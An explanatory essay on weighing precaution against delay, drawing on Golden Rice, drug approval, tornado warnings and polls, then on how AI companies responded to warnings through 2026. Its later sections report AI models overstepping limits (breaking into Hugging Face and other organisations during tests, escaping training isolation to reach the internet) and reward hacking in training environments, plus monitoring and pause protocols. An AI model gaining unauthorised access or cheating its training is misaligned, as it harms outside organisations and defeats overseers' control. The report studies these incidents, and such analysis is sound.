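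People disagree about how much of the delay was due to regulation. The first version of the rice contained too little beta-carotene to help much, and a version with far more arrived only in 2005. Breeders then had to cross it with local varieties. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that the rice still wasn't ready, because it had yielded less than ordinary varieties in field trials. Indian breeders who worked with one line of it got stunted plants because the added DNA had disrupted one of the rice's own genes.

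Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors of Golden Rice, blames regulation for most of the lost time. His supporters add that the rules made field trials slow and expensive, so breeders found problems such as stunted growth later than they should have. This is plausible, so nobody can neatly separate the technical delays from the regulatory ones. Opponents also caused some of the delay directly by destroying a trial plot in the Philippines in 2013. The Philippine government approved the rice for farming in 2021, but a court revoked the permit in 2024.

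The figure of 1.4 million years is therefore closer to an upper limit on the years India lost to regulation than to a measurement of them. If half the delay was technical, the figure falls to about 700,000. It also depends on how many people would have eaten the rice. An earlier study of India, which such estimates draw on, found that the rice might remove anywhere from less than a tenth to more than half of the harm from vitamin A deficiency.

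### Drugs approved too late or too soon

Drug regulators have better data than anyone had about Golden Rice, because they see trial results before they decide. They can still approve a useless drug or reject a good one. American regulators usually approve a drug only if a useless one would have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of doing as well in the trial.

In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated which threshold would do patients the least harm overall. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has no good treatment, the best threshold was between 24 and 28 per cent. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 per cent. The existing rule is therefore far too strict for pancreatic cancer and slightly too lax for prostate cancer.

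Suppose, for illustration, that under the usual standard regulators approve 2.5 of every 100 useless drugs and reject 20 of every 100 good ones. If they loosen the standard so that 25 of the useless drugs pass, they reject only about 2 of the good ones. For every 100 drugs of each kind, patients get about 18 more good drugs and 22.5 more useless ones. That exchange is worth making for people who will otherwise die within a year, but not for people who could live for decades with existing treatments.

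The calculation leaves out how companies would respond. If approval became much easier, they might submit more drugs they had little reason to think would work, and regulators would then approve more useless ones than the example suggests.

From 1992, American drug companies paid fees that allowed the Food and Drug Administration to hire more reviewers, and approvals became faster. In 2008, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that the faster approvals saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most 56,000. They converted the first figure from the drugs' economic value instead of counting patients, so it is less certain than it looks.

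Even so, the study is good evidence that regulators can reduce the cost of caution without demanding less proof. But hurrying carries risk. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs approved just before a review deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although the agency disputed some of their data.

### Acting too late

Anyone who measures only the costs of restraint will tend to favor less of it. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* includes an estimate of the harm from restricting a technology too late. The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993, though by 1965 there was already good reason to suspect, but not proof, that it caused mesothelioma, a deadly cancer of the lining of the lungs. According to the estimate, a ban in 1965 would have spared about 34,000 victims and saved €19 billion in clean-up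 and compensation.

That is about 1,200 deaths for each year of delay, slightly more than the 1,100 a year from Germany's nuclear closures, even though the Netherlands has about a fifth as many people. The monetary costs are not comparable, because most of the German total is the value of the lives lost, which the Dutch total leaves out.

The Dutch figure is also modelled, and it assumes that builders in 1965 could have switched to something safer. Hindsight affects both comparisons. People study asbestos because it turned out to be deadly, and they study Germany's reactors knowing that none melted down. The two cases show that restricting a technology by mistake and restricting one too late can kill similar numbers of people, but they don't show which mistake is more common.

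### Delay and stagnation in numbers

These studies mostly measure the cost of a delay or a worse substitute, not the cost of stagnation, which is much larger. If incomes normally grow by 2 per cent a year, a one-year delay loses people about 1.7 times today's annual income in total over 50 years, while a permanent fall to 1 per cent growth loses them about 21 times today's annual income.

A small but permanent burden on research can do more damage than a short, total stop. If the burden cuts growth from 2 per cent a year to 1.96, people are about 2 per cent poorer after 50 years than they would otherwise have been. That is the same loss as from the one-year delay, and it keeps growing.

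The economic cost of Japan's shutdown looks modest on this scale. Neidell and colleagues cite a government figure of 0.65 per cent of national income a year for the replacement fuel, or about four months of growth at 2 per cent. That is too small to count as stagnation, though the deaths are no less serious.

Researchers can rarely measure stagnation, because they would have to know what people would have invented. The economist Sam Peltzman came close in 1973 by studying a 1962 American law that required companies to prove that new drugs worked. He concluded that the law had reduced the number of new drugs by more than half. But the number also fell in Britain, which had not passed the same law, so the law probably explains only part of the drop. Some of the missing drugs would also have been useless, and the law was meant to keep those off the market.

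### What carries over to AI

Jarvis and colleagues could estimate the cost of closing a reactor because they knew what would replace its electricity and roughly how many people coal smoke kills. Nobody has comparable figures for a delay in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Bostrom's figure of about 170,000 deaths a day counts everyone who dies, not the number of people an earlier release would save. To estimate how many it would save, a researcher would need to know which treatments a better model would help discover, how soon patients would get them, and how many of those treatments people would have discovered without it.

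Golden Rice is a warning against assuming, as critics of a delay tend to, that the product is ready and only the rules are holding it back. A promising drug found with a model must still go through trials, so delaying the model's release by a year may delay the treatment by less than a year.

Holding back new models also differs from shutting reactors because people can keep using existing models. Suppose those are worth 100 a year to society and the next generation would be worth 130. Society then loses 30 from a one-year delay, not 130. The loss would grow if the pause lasted long enough to hold back several generations. Neidell and colleagues similarly note that new nuclear plants are expensive to build while existing ones are cheap to run, so a case for keeping the old ones open is not necessarily a case for building more.

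The drug studies suggest that the standard of proof should depend on how badly people need the technology and how good the alternatives are. This is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which may help both a patient with pancreatic cancer and someone who wants to make a weapon. A bad drug also mostly harms the people who take it, and regulators can withdraw it. Regulators could set different standards for different uses of a model, but that works only for dangers that come from how people use it, not for a model that might be dangerous as soon as it exists.

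The nuclear calculations also depend on the damage from an accident being limited. Jarvis and colleagues could reject the closures because they could estimate the cost of even a Fukushima-scale accident in Germany. There is no agreed estimate for an accident that might kill everyone, but measuring the cost of delay would still help people see how much they were giving up for the extra safety.

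## Experiments, field studies and surveys on how people respond to warnings

Japan and Germany closed their reactors after the widely watched Fukushima accident. Most warnings have to change people's behavior without such an accident, and keep changing it after some warnings have proved wrong. Weather researchers have studied the effect of false alarms most closely, because forecasters issue so many warnings of events that don't happen.

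### Tornadoes and the cry-wolf effect

About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado follows. Forecasters worry that people will learn to ignore warnings as a result. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found evidence of this in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), which compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in parts of the country with different shares of false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical gap between an area and the average), a tornado killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people and injured between 14 and 32 per cent more, other things being equal.

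They also found that reducing false alarms and giving people more notice had effects of about the same size, so forecasters couldn't save lives by trading one for the other. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, forecasters later began to demand stronger evidence before issuing a warning, which meant fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes. Simmons told the newspaper in 2017 that this had merit, though his earlier estimates suggest that the gains and losses would roughly cancel out.

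Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion, finding that a county's false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they had taken precautions after a warning. They surveyed about 4,000 adults online in twelve southeastern states, the region with the most tornado deaths, and used postcodes to match each person to five years of warnings in their county.

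Most respondents had little idea how often the warnings were wrong. On average they estimated that 39 per cent of warnings were false alarms, while the true average for their counties was about 87 per cent. Their estimates also had almost no correlation with their own county's actual rate (about 0.01).

People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to report taking precautions. Each extra percentage point in their guess at the false alarm rate went with about 0.8 per cent higher odds of doing so, so the odds for someone who guessed 60 per cent were about 38 per cent higher than for someone who guessed 20. Lim and colleagues call their findings puzzling. Perhaps people who take shelter from a tornado that never comes are more likely to remember the false alarm than people who stay put.

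When asked how false alarms affected them, 58 per cent of respondents agreed that they became more likely to listen to the next warning and follow directions. But 44 per cent agreed that they became more critical of later warnings, and 38 per cent that they would second-guess them. Respondents also reported feeling relief and gratitude when no tornado came, and no more anger than during the warning. Lim and colleagues advise undecided forecasters to issue the warning.

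The two studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries. Lim and colleagues asked people to recall their own behaviour, so their survey left out anyone who had died in a tornado. Most of the southeastern counties also had very high false-alarm ratios, and about 30 per cent of the respondents lived where every warning in the five years had been false. A survey of such places can't show much about how people would respond if most warnings were right.

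Simmons and Sutter's result has a weakness too, because casualty records don't show whether anyone ignored a warning. Storms in some areas may be both harder to forecast and deadlier for a reason their statistics missed. It is also unclear how people could react to a false-alarm ratio they misjudge so badly. But Lim and colleagues discuss an earlier national survey of 804 people, whose guesses again didn't match the records. It found that people in counties with more false alarms were still less likely to take shelter. They may have learned to ignore sirens without keeping track of how many were false.

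False alarms probably do some harm, but much less than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Failing to warn does harm too. Lim and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Joseph Ripberger and others, in which both false alarms and missed tornadoes lowered people's trust in the National Weather Service.

### An experiment with icy roads

In a laboratory, researchers can change the number of false alarms and keep everything else the same. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment that did this with a game about salting roads. LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the details. Each of 354 students played the manager of a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 in play money, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000. By the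 cost-loss rule, the students should have salted whenever the chance of frost was at least 20 per cent.

Most of the students got advice from a computer, which recommended salting when the chance of frost reached a threshold that differed between groups. Lower thresholds led to more false alarms. Some students also saw the chance of frost.

| Computer advises salting at | Share of its advice that was a false alarm | Average cost per night, advice only | Average cost per night, advice and chance of frost |
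|---|---|---|---|
| **10%** | 68% | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| **20%** | 64% | $1,050 | $991 |
| **30%** | 60% | $1,033 | $994 |
| **40%** | 53% | $1,042 | $997 |

These are expected costs, so they don't depend on luck with the weather. Students who got no advice averaged $1,084, and perfect play would have cost $920.

For students who saw only the advice, raising the threshold from 20 to 30 per cent saved about $16 a night, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping the threshold at 20 per cent but also telling them the probability of frost saved $59, which was very unlikely to be due to chance. The advice alone closed about a fifth of the gap between unaided and perfect play, and adding the probability raised this to more than half. Students also followed the advice more often when they could see the probability.

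Students tended to trust the computer more when it gave fewer false alarms, but they didn't always follow its advice when they trusted it. At the 40 per cent threshold they trusted it about as much as at 30 per cent, yet their choices matched its advice no more often than those of students who had never seen the advice. LeClerc suspects that the computer was missing too many freezing nights at that threshold.

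In an earlier version of the game, students abandoned the advice after an average of only three nights. Explaining the reasoning behind the advice did not help. In another version, students who first received inaccurate forecasts did not regain trust in them when the forecasts improved.

The participants were students playing for a few dollars, and false alarms always made up more than half of the computer's advice. The result still supports Richardson's advice that forecasters give probabilities, which critics of a technology could also follow. Ugarov (2023) estimates that adding probabilities to real tornado warnings would reduce both deaths and the overall cost of the time people spend sheltering. Critics who exaggerate to offset a developer's carelessness lose much of the benefit of giving probabilities.

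### Fear as a motive

Researchers have argued for decades about whether frightening people makes them act. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours frightening messages, while the Drug Free Action Alliance thinks they don't work. Critics argue that such messages make people defensive.

The largest review mostly supports the agency. In *Appealing to Fear* (2015), Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations on attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined, which means the average person who saw one scored higher than about 61 per cent of people in the comparison groups. The effect was larger when the message also told people what they could do about the danger, and when they had to do it only once.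 Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which frightening messages backfired.

There is good evidence that fear can motivate people, but the effect is modest, and it is weaker for behaviour that people have to keep up. This matters here because restraining a technology usually takes years.

*Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* summarises a common theory of fear appeals. According to the theory, people who feel threatened try to reduce the danger if they think they can do something about it. If they feel helpless, they try to reduce their fear instead, for example by avoiding the subject or deciding that the danger is exaggerated. This supports Brown and Duguid's complaint about alarm without a visible remedy, a complaint that also applies to Dupuy's fixed catastrophe.

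People don't always act on a warning, even when they have a clear way to avoid the danger. Before Hurricane Ike in 2008, officials ordered people on the American Gulf Coast to leave and warned them of "certain death". According to LeClerc, 40 per cent of them did not comply.

Changing what people say is much easier than changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that frightening messages generally improved attitudes to vaccination and made people more willing to recommend it or say they intended to get it. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared tetanus flipcharts with and without a frightening message and found no difference.

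Madalina Vlasceanu and an international team found a similar gap in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (2024), which tested eleven short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Presenting frightening facts about climate change increased people's willingness to share information on social media by about 12 per cent, more than any other intervention. Support for climate policies rose most when people wrote a letter to a member of a future generation, but only by 2.6 per cent.

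The researchers also tested whether people would make an effort. Participants could do the dull task of searching pages of numbers for particular digits, and the researchers paid for a tree for each page completed. None of the eleven interventions increased the number of trees, and several reduced it. Some people may have run out of patience after a longer intervention. Even so, judging the gloomy message by how widely it spread would have greatly overestimated how much it made people do.

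### Warnings about AI

Critics of warnings about human extinction often say that they distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions about loans or jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, participants read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

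This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry about AI. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a parliament may have time for only one AI bill in a session. The experiments also measured only concern, so they can't show whether worried readers would do anything that took effort, and the tree-planting results give some reason to doubt that they would.

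Public pressure could still restrain developers without much effort from each person, because voting for a candidate who promises regulation is no harder than voting for one who doesn't. Opinion polls are therefore more relevant to AI than to tornadoes, where each person has to take shelter himself. But the answers depend a good deal on the question. These four polls all covered American adults:

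| Pollster | Sample and date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rethink Priorities** | About 2,400 people, April 2023 | Support or oppose a pause on some AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| **Pew Research Center** | 5,410 people, August 2024 | Whether the government will go too far in regulating AI or "not go far enough" | 58% not far enough, 21% too far |
| **Gallup** | 3,128 people, April and May 2025 | Keep safety rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% develop quickly |
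| **Future of Life Institute** | 2,000 people, September and October 2025 | When, if ever, anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

Rethink Priorities asked about a pause and Gallup, two years later, asked about keeping rules. A person could easily oppose the first and support the second, so the table doesn't show that support for slowing AI rose from 51 to 80 per cent. Wording matters even when pollsters ask about the same policy. In YouGov polls from the same spring as the Rethink Priorities poll, between 58 and 61 per cent supported a pause, and Rethink Priorities suggested that its own more neutral wording might explain its lower figure of 51 per cent.

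The last figure in the table, the Future of Life Institute's 64 per cent, needs the most care, partly because the institute campaigns for limits on AI and organised the open letter of March 2023. The figure also combines people who want a moratorium until safety is proven with people who answered "never" and want permanent renunciation. The first group may be divided too, since "proven safe" could mean passing a demanding test or, as in the strictest reading of the Wingspread statement, satisfying a standard that no product could meet.

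Of the four pollsters, only Gallup explicitly made people choose between safety rules and speed, and it did not say what they might lose if development slowed. Support would probably fall if the question mentioned a delayed cancer treatment and rise if it mentioned a recent accident, though neither wording would be dishonest. All four polls predate September 2026, when several heads of AI companies called for pacing, so opinion may have changed since.

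The polls show that many Americans are willing to accept slower AI development in principle, but not that warnings caused this. People may distrust technology companies or fear for their jobs without having heard an argument about extinction.

### What researchers and forecasters believe

AI researchers are more divided than the public. In autumn 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The survey asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, 27 per cent the current speed and 38 per cent faster progress. Because the change would affect all projects equally, those who chose faster progress must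 have had reasons other than the worry that a careless rival would take the lead.

The researchers AI Impacts surveyed gave different estimates of the danger depending on how the question described it. One group was asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Another group, chosen at random, was asked how likely this was to happen through "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median was 10 per cent. The narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause the catastrophe. The 10 per cent figure that Henriques mentions from the 2022 survey also came from the narrower question, while the broader question in that survey produced 5 per cent.

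The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect among members of the public. When it asked college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100, their median answer was about 5 per cent. The median fell to about 1 in 15 million when it asked for an answer in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events for comparison. Most people evidently have no settled estimate, so their answers can depend on how the question is asked.

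Careful forecasters disagree as well. In 2022 the institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people who had excelled in earlier forecasting contests, spent months exchanging arguments. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. Under the cost-loss rule, a precaution that eliminated the risk but sacrificed 1 per cent of what extinction would destroy would be worth taking on the experts' figure, but not on the superforecasters'.

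Neither group has a track record of predicting extinctions, but both have a short one on AI, and both underestimated its progress. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. An AI reached it in July 2025. The experts came closer, which is a reason to trust them somewhat more about the speed of AI progress. It is a poor reason to trust them more about extinction, because the institute found that people who did better on the short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-term danger.

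Surveys measure what people believe about a danger, and those beliefs can be far from accurate. If every AI researcher doubled their estimate of the risk after reading the same alarming essay, the survey median would double even though the risk hadn't changed. Surveys can still show that informed people take a danger seriously, which may be enough to justify research or testing. But a regulator who uses a survey median as the probability in a decision model should also try half and a tenth of that number to see whether the decision changes.

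### A catastrophe that could happen only once

People who get a tornado warning are supposed to do something quick and familiar, and within an hour or so they know whether a tornado came. Forecasters can then count their hits and misses and adjust. A warning that AI might kill everyone has no such deadline, so nobody can score it the same way.

The cry-wolf problem is hard to predict for AI. Repeated alarms about extinction might damage trust less than false tornado warnings do, because no particular day proves them wrong. They might also damage it more. LeClerc notes that people tend to overweight a small probability when they read about it, but judge the same event less likely when they learn from experience. People who live with tornado warnings occasionally see a disaster that reminds them why the warnings exist, while people who hear extinction warnings can only experience nothing happening.

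The benefit of stating probabilities also carries over only partly to warnings of catastrophe. A student in the road-salting game could judge over 60 nights whether frost came roughly as often as the forecasts implied, but nobody can check a single forecast of a 5 per cent chance of extinction that way. Giving the number is still better than saying that extinction is certain, but people can't learn to trust it from experience, as they can with a weather forecaster's numbers.

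Most of these studies also involve ordinary people answering polls or deciding whether to take shelter or get vaccinated. A decision to delay an AI model would fall to a few executives and officials, who have better information than the public and much more to lose by waiting. The finding that students abandoned a computer's advice after three nights is therefore weak evidence of how a company's board would respond to repeated warnings from a safety team.

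Critics can make their warnings more like weather forecasts by predicting smaller things that would happen sooner. For example, someone who expects AI to escape human control could publish an estimate of how likely the next model is to evade its monitoring in a specified test, before the test is run. After 20 or 30 such predictions, other people could see whether his probabilities were too high or too low. A good record would not prove that he was right about extinction, but it would be a better reason to listen to him than his confidence. A bad record would be a fair reason to discount his next warning.

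## What AI companies and governments have done in response to warnings

The students who salted imaginary roads had only a few dollars at stake, whereas AI companies have had to consider customers, investors and rivals each time someone warned them. Much of what the companies have done since 2019 is public. But the warnings weren't randomly assigned, so although we can see what happened after each one, we often can't tell whether the warning caused it.

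### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text in plausible English. The company held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI and four outside research groups studied how convincing the model's text was and whether software could detect it.

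OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could mean that the fear was groundless or that the slow release had worked. Two recent graduates had provided better evidence in August, when they copied the full model using about $50,000 worth of computing and put their version online. No wave of fake news followed. As with Italy and the year-2000 bug, skipping the precaution caused no obvious harm, so the last months of OpenAI's delay probably prevented very little.

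OpenAI misjudged which model would cause harm, but it was right about the kind of harm, since people now use much better models to write spam and propaganda. The mistake did little damage because researchers only had to wait nine months for a model that nobody was yet selling.

### The open letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute published its open letter in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it. They asked for a pause of at least six months, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories refused. No leading company announced a pause. Musk signed the letter and launched xAI four months later. In April 2023, Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but companies often wait between large training runs, so his statement is weak evidence that the letter influenced him.

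Like Koh and Sanguanmoo, Amodei thinks the pause was premature. According to Business Standard, he says slowing down made little sense because the models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks.

One of Koh and Sanguanmoo's reasons, that stronger models had not caused significant harm, was easier to defend in June 2026 than after the break-ins that came to light that summer. But the break-ins don't justify the pause, because a six-month pause from March 2023 would have ended almost three years before they came to light. A defender of the pause would have to name a safety result that researchers could have reached in those months without newer models and that would still have mattered in 2026.

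The March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems may have been useful even though nobody paused. Seven companies made safety promises to the White House that July. In October President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to share their test results with the government. Britain held an international summit in November and set up an institute to test models. In December European Union negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose AI.

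All of this came after the letter, but also after ChatGPT, which had made AI a political subject in late 2022. European governments had proposed covering general-purpose AI that December, before the letter was written. Official papers could help settle how much credit the letter deserves. It had an effect if drafts of Biden's order or plans for the British summit changed in April 2023 and the officials involved named the letter as a reason, but it deserves little credit if the plans already existed. Counting newspaper articles or speeches would be less helpful, because GPT-4 and the letter came out in the same fortnight.

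Both readings could be correct, since one is about the pause and the other is about the warning.

### Promises to pause

Later in 2023, the companies began to make their precautions depend more on what their models could do. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. Both work in roughly the same way. The company lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, tests its models for them, and decides in advance what safeguards each level of capability requires. If a model reaches a level before the safeguards are ready, the company is supposed to hold it back.

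This resembles Sunstein's scale, in which stronger evidence of harm brings a stronger response. People who disagree about the chance of catastrophe can still agree on such a rule, because it requires little if the dangerous capability never appears. The main weakness is that the company writes the tests, marks them and can rewrite the rules.

The companies have since rewritten the rules in ways that make them less likely to stop. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to stay more protective than the rival. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its original promise to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its safeguards, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its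 competitors.

These changes follow the reasoning of Max More's objection to Joy, that responsible people who hold back alone only leave the technology to others. The objection has some force, but a company can nearly always point to a rival close behind. A promise that applies only when a company has a comfortable lead is weakest in a close race, when developers are also most tempted to cut corners.

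In August 2026, OpenAI slowed development of a new model, Astra, after early results suggested that it might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's framework. A model at that level could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading AI company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

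OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published 25 days after that announcement, confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and judged its safeguards good enough for release. The company planned to limit the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

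This is close to what the framework's designers intended. A measurement triggered the precaution before Astra had harmed anyone, and the company added safeguards instead of abandoning the model. But OpenAI took less than four weeks to clear a model it considered a critical danger, after holding back GPT-2 for nine months because the model could write convincing paragraphs. In 2026 it had far more staff and better tests, but also paying customers and close rivals. Outsiders can't tell how much each of these shortened the wait.

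### The pauses of 2026

The frameworks concentrated on what a model might do after release, but the year's best-known accidents happened while companies were still testing models. In July, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then found that its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Meta and Google later reported similar incidents, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

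An OpenAI test to see how dangerous its models could be led to the break-in at Hugging Face, even though testing usually seems like the mildest response to a warning. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it already used for customers, which it believes would have prevented the break-in.

The table lists the main stops that OpenAI and Anthropic have described. Most involve reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks in artificial environments and is rewarded for success.

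| Company and start | What stopped | How long | Stated reason | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic, April** | Changes to its training environments | About a month | Flaws were appearing faster than staff could check them | Staff had to fix and recertify flawed environments |
| **OpenAI, summer** | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | The Hugging Face break-in and early results from Astra | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
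| **OpenAI, summer** | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same | New safety and security requirements in place |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Hacking tests of unreleased models | Briefly inside the company, longer outside; all running again by 31 August | Unauthorised access during tests | New monitoring, and agreed practices for outside testers |
| **Anthropic, summer** | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | The same | New monitoring, and a manual review for some |
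| **OpenAI, September** | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model gained limited internet access | Repairs to the flaws that testing found |
| **OpenAI, September** | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Still listed as held back on 18 November | Concern about unauthorised behaviour | The model meets OpenAI's safety standards |
| **Anthropic, November** | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, until January | A higher standard of safety, with no incident behind it | Anthropic is satisfied with its progress on safety |

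None of these stopped all AI work. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the summer, and Anthropic has continued smaller-scale research during its winter delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The stops were also short. OpenAI's two-week and 11-day pauses totaled 25 days, about a seventh of the time the 2023 letter asked for.

OpenAI's September pause looks good in terms of what people learned from it. The company set teams of AI agents to attack its research systems, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that they could use to reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the flaws before it restarted training. One was in a compression tool that many other companies use, so the repair also helped people outside OpenAI.

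The same findings reflect badly on the summer pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that the company had strengthened the isolation of its training systems. About three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another model escaped. OpenAI says it contained that incident, so the earlier work may have limited the damage, but it clearly did not stop models from escaping.

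In a test modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets in 56 per cent of attempts and Astra in none. Four weeks after publishing these figures, OpenAI halted the release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, over unauthorised behaviour. A company therefore has to test each new model from scratch, even if it found the previous one safe.

The best evidence that a precaution prevented harm comes from Anthropic's April freeze, which began months before the break-ins. Staff had found that some training environments rewarded models for cheating. During the freeze they flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for various faults and returned each one to use only after repairing it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a later test of the effects of environments that reward cheating. The company trained a model on 80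 environments that were open to cheating, then compared it with the same model before that training. In simulations the retrained model was willing to attack outside systems to complete a task, and neither the original nor Anthropic's public models went as far.

The biologists made the same kind of comparison when they exposed mice to altered bacteria. The experiment shows that cheating in training can produce dangerous behaviour. It doesn't show how much the freeze achieved, because a model trained only on faulty environments is exposed to them much more than one trained on a mixture. Anthropic also designed and ran the experiment itself.

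### What the pauses cost

The companies have published few figures on cost. OpenAI says that meeting the new standards led to "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimates that its new monitoring needs roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the activity being monitored. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

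In the spring, Anthropic also had to move about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. During the winter delay it has been moving more than 100 other employees to safety and related work. It says it has fixed more than 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems, though the count alone gives little indication of how serious they were.

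Restricting an AI model to stop attackers can also hurt customers who defend computer systems, because they want the same abilities. Anthropic suspended its newest models in June 2026, soon after giving more than 150 organisations access to one of them. Josh Kamdjou, who runs an email security company, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* that understanding a weakness is very different from carrying out an attack, and that the model did not necessarily need restricting yet.

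Nobody has measured the wider loss, such as research that scientists could have done with a model they didn't get. The loss from a two-week pause is probably small, since people could still use existing models. Monitoring may cause a larger loss because, unlike a pause, it doesn't end.

### Alarms inside the companies

Most people who warn AI companies are outsiders, but the companies also have their own automatic alarms and safety staff. How the companies respond to these alarms is better evidence about the cry-wolf problem than any experiment with students.

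OpenAI missed some early warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in. Its agents had behaved in worrying ways weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The company's investigation also found that training may have accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour that led to the break-in.

At Anthropic, software flagged faulty training environments, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms, so some of the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. The company doesn't say why, but the reviewers had more flags than they could keep up with, and that pressure may have led them to dismiss flags without checking them properly. Anthropic responded by making flags harder to dismiss.

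Some dangers come without warning. In its later study of the July incidents, Anthropic said its pre-release checks had not revealed that its models could misbehave so severely.

OpenAI's new monitoring rule handles doubtful alarms sensibly. When the system reports a likely breach of an important security boundary, three teams get a message. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, as the Wingspread statement would require. Pausing one training run for an afternoon does little harm, so by the cost-loss rule the policy would be worthwhile even if most of the alarms were false.

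### Where the laws put the burden of proof

Governments have mostly left the decision to stop with the companies. Their rules differ in what a developer has to show, and when.

| Rule | What it requires | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, high-risk uses** | Checks and documents before sale | The developer shows that the system meets the requirements |
| **EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models** | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report incidents | The developer has to argue its way out of the category; regulators need grounds to restrict a model |
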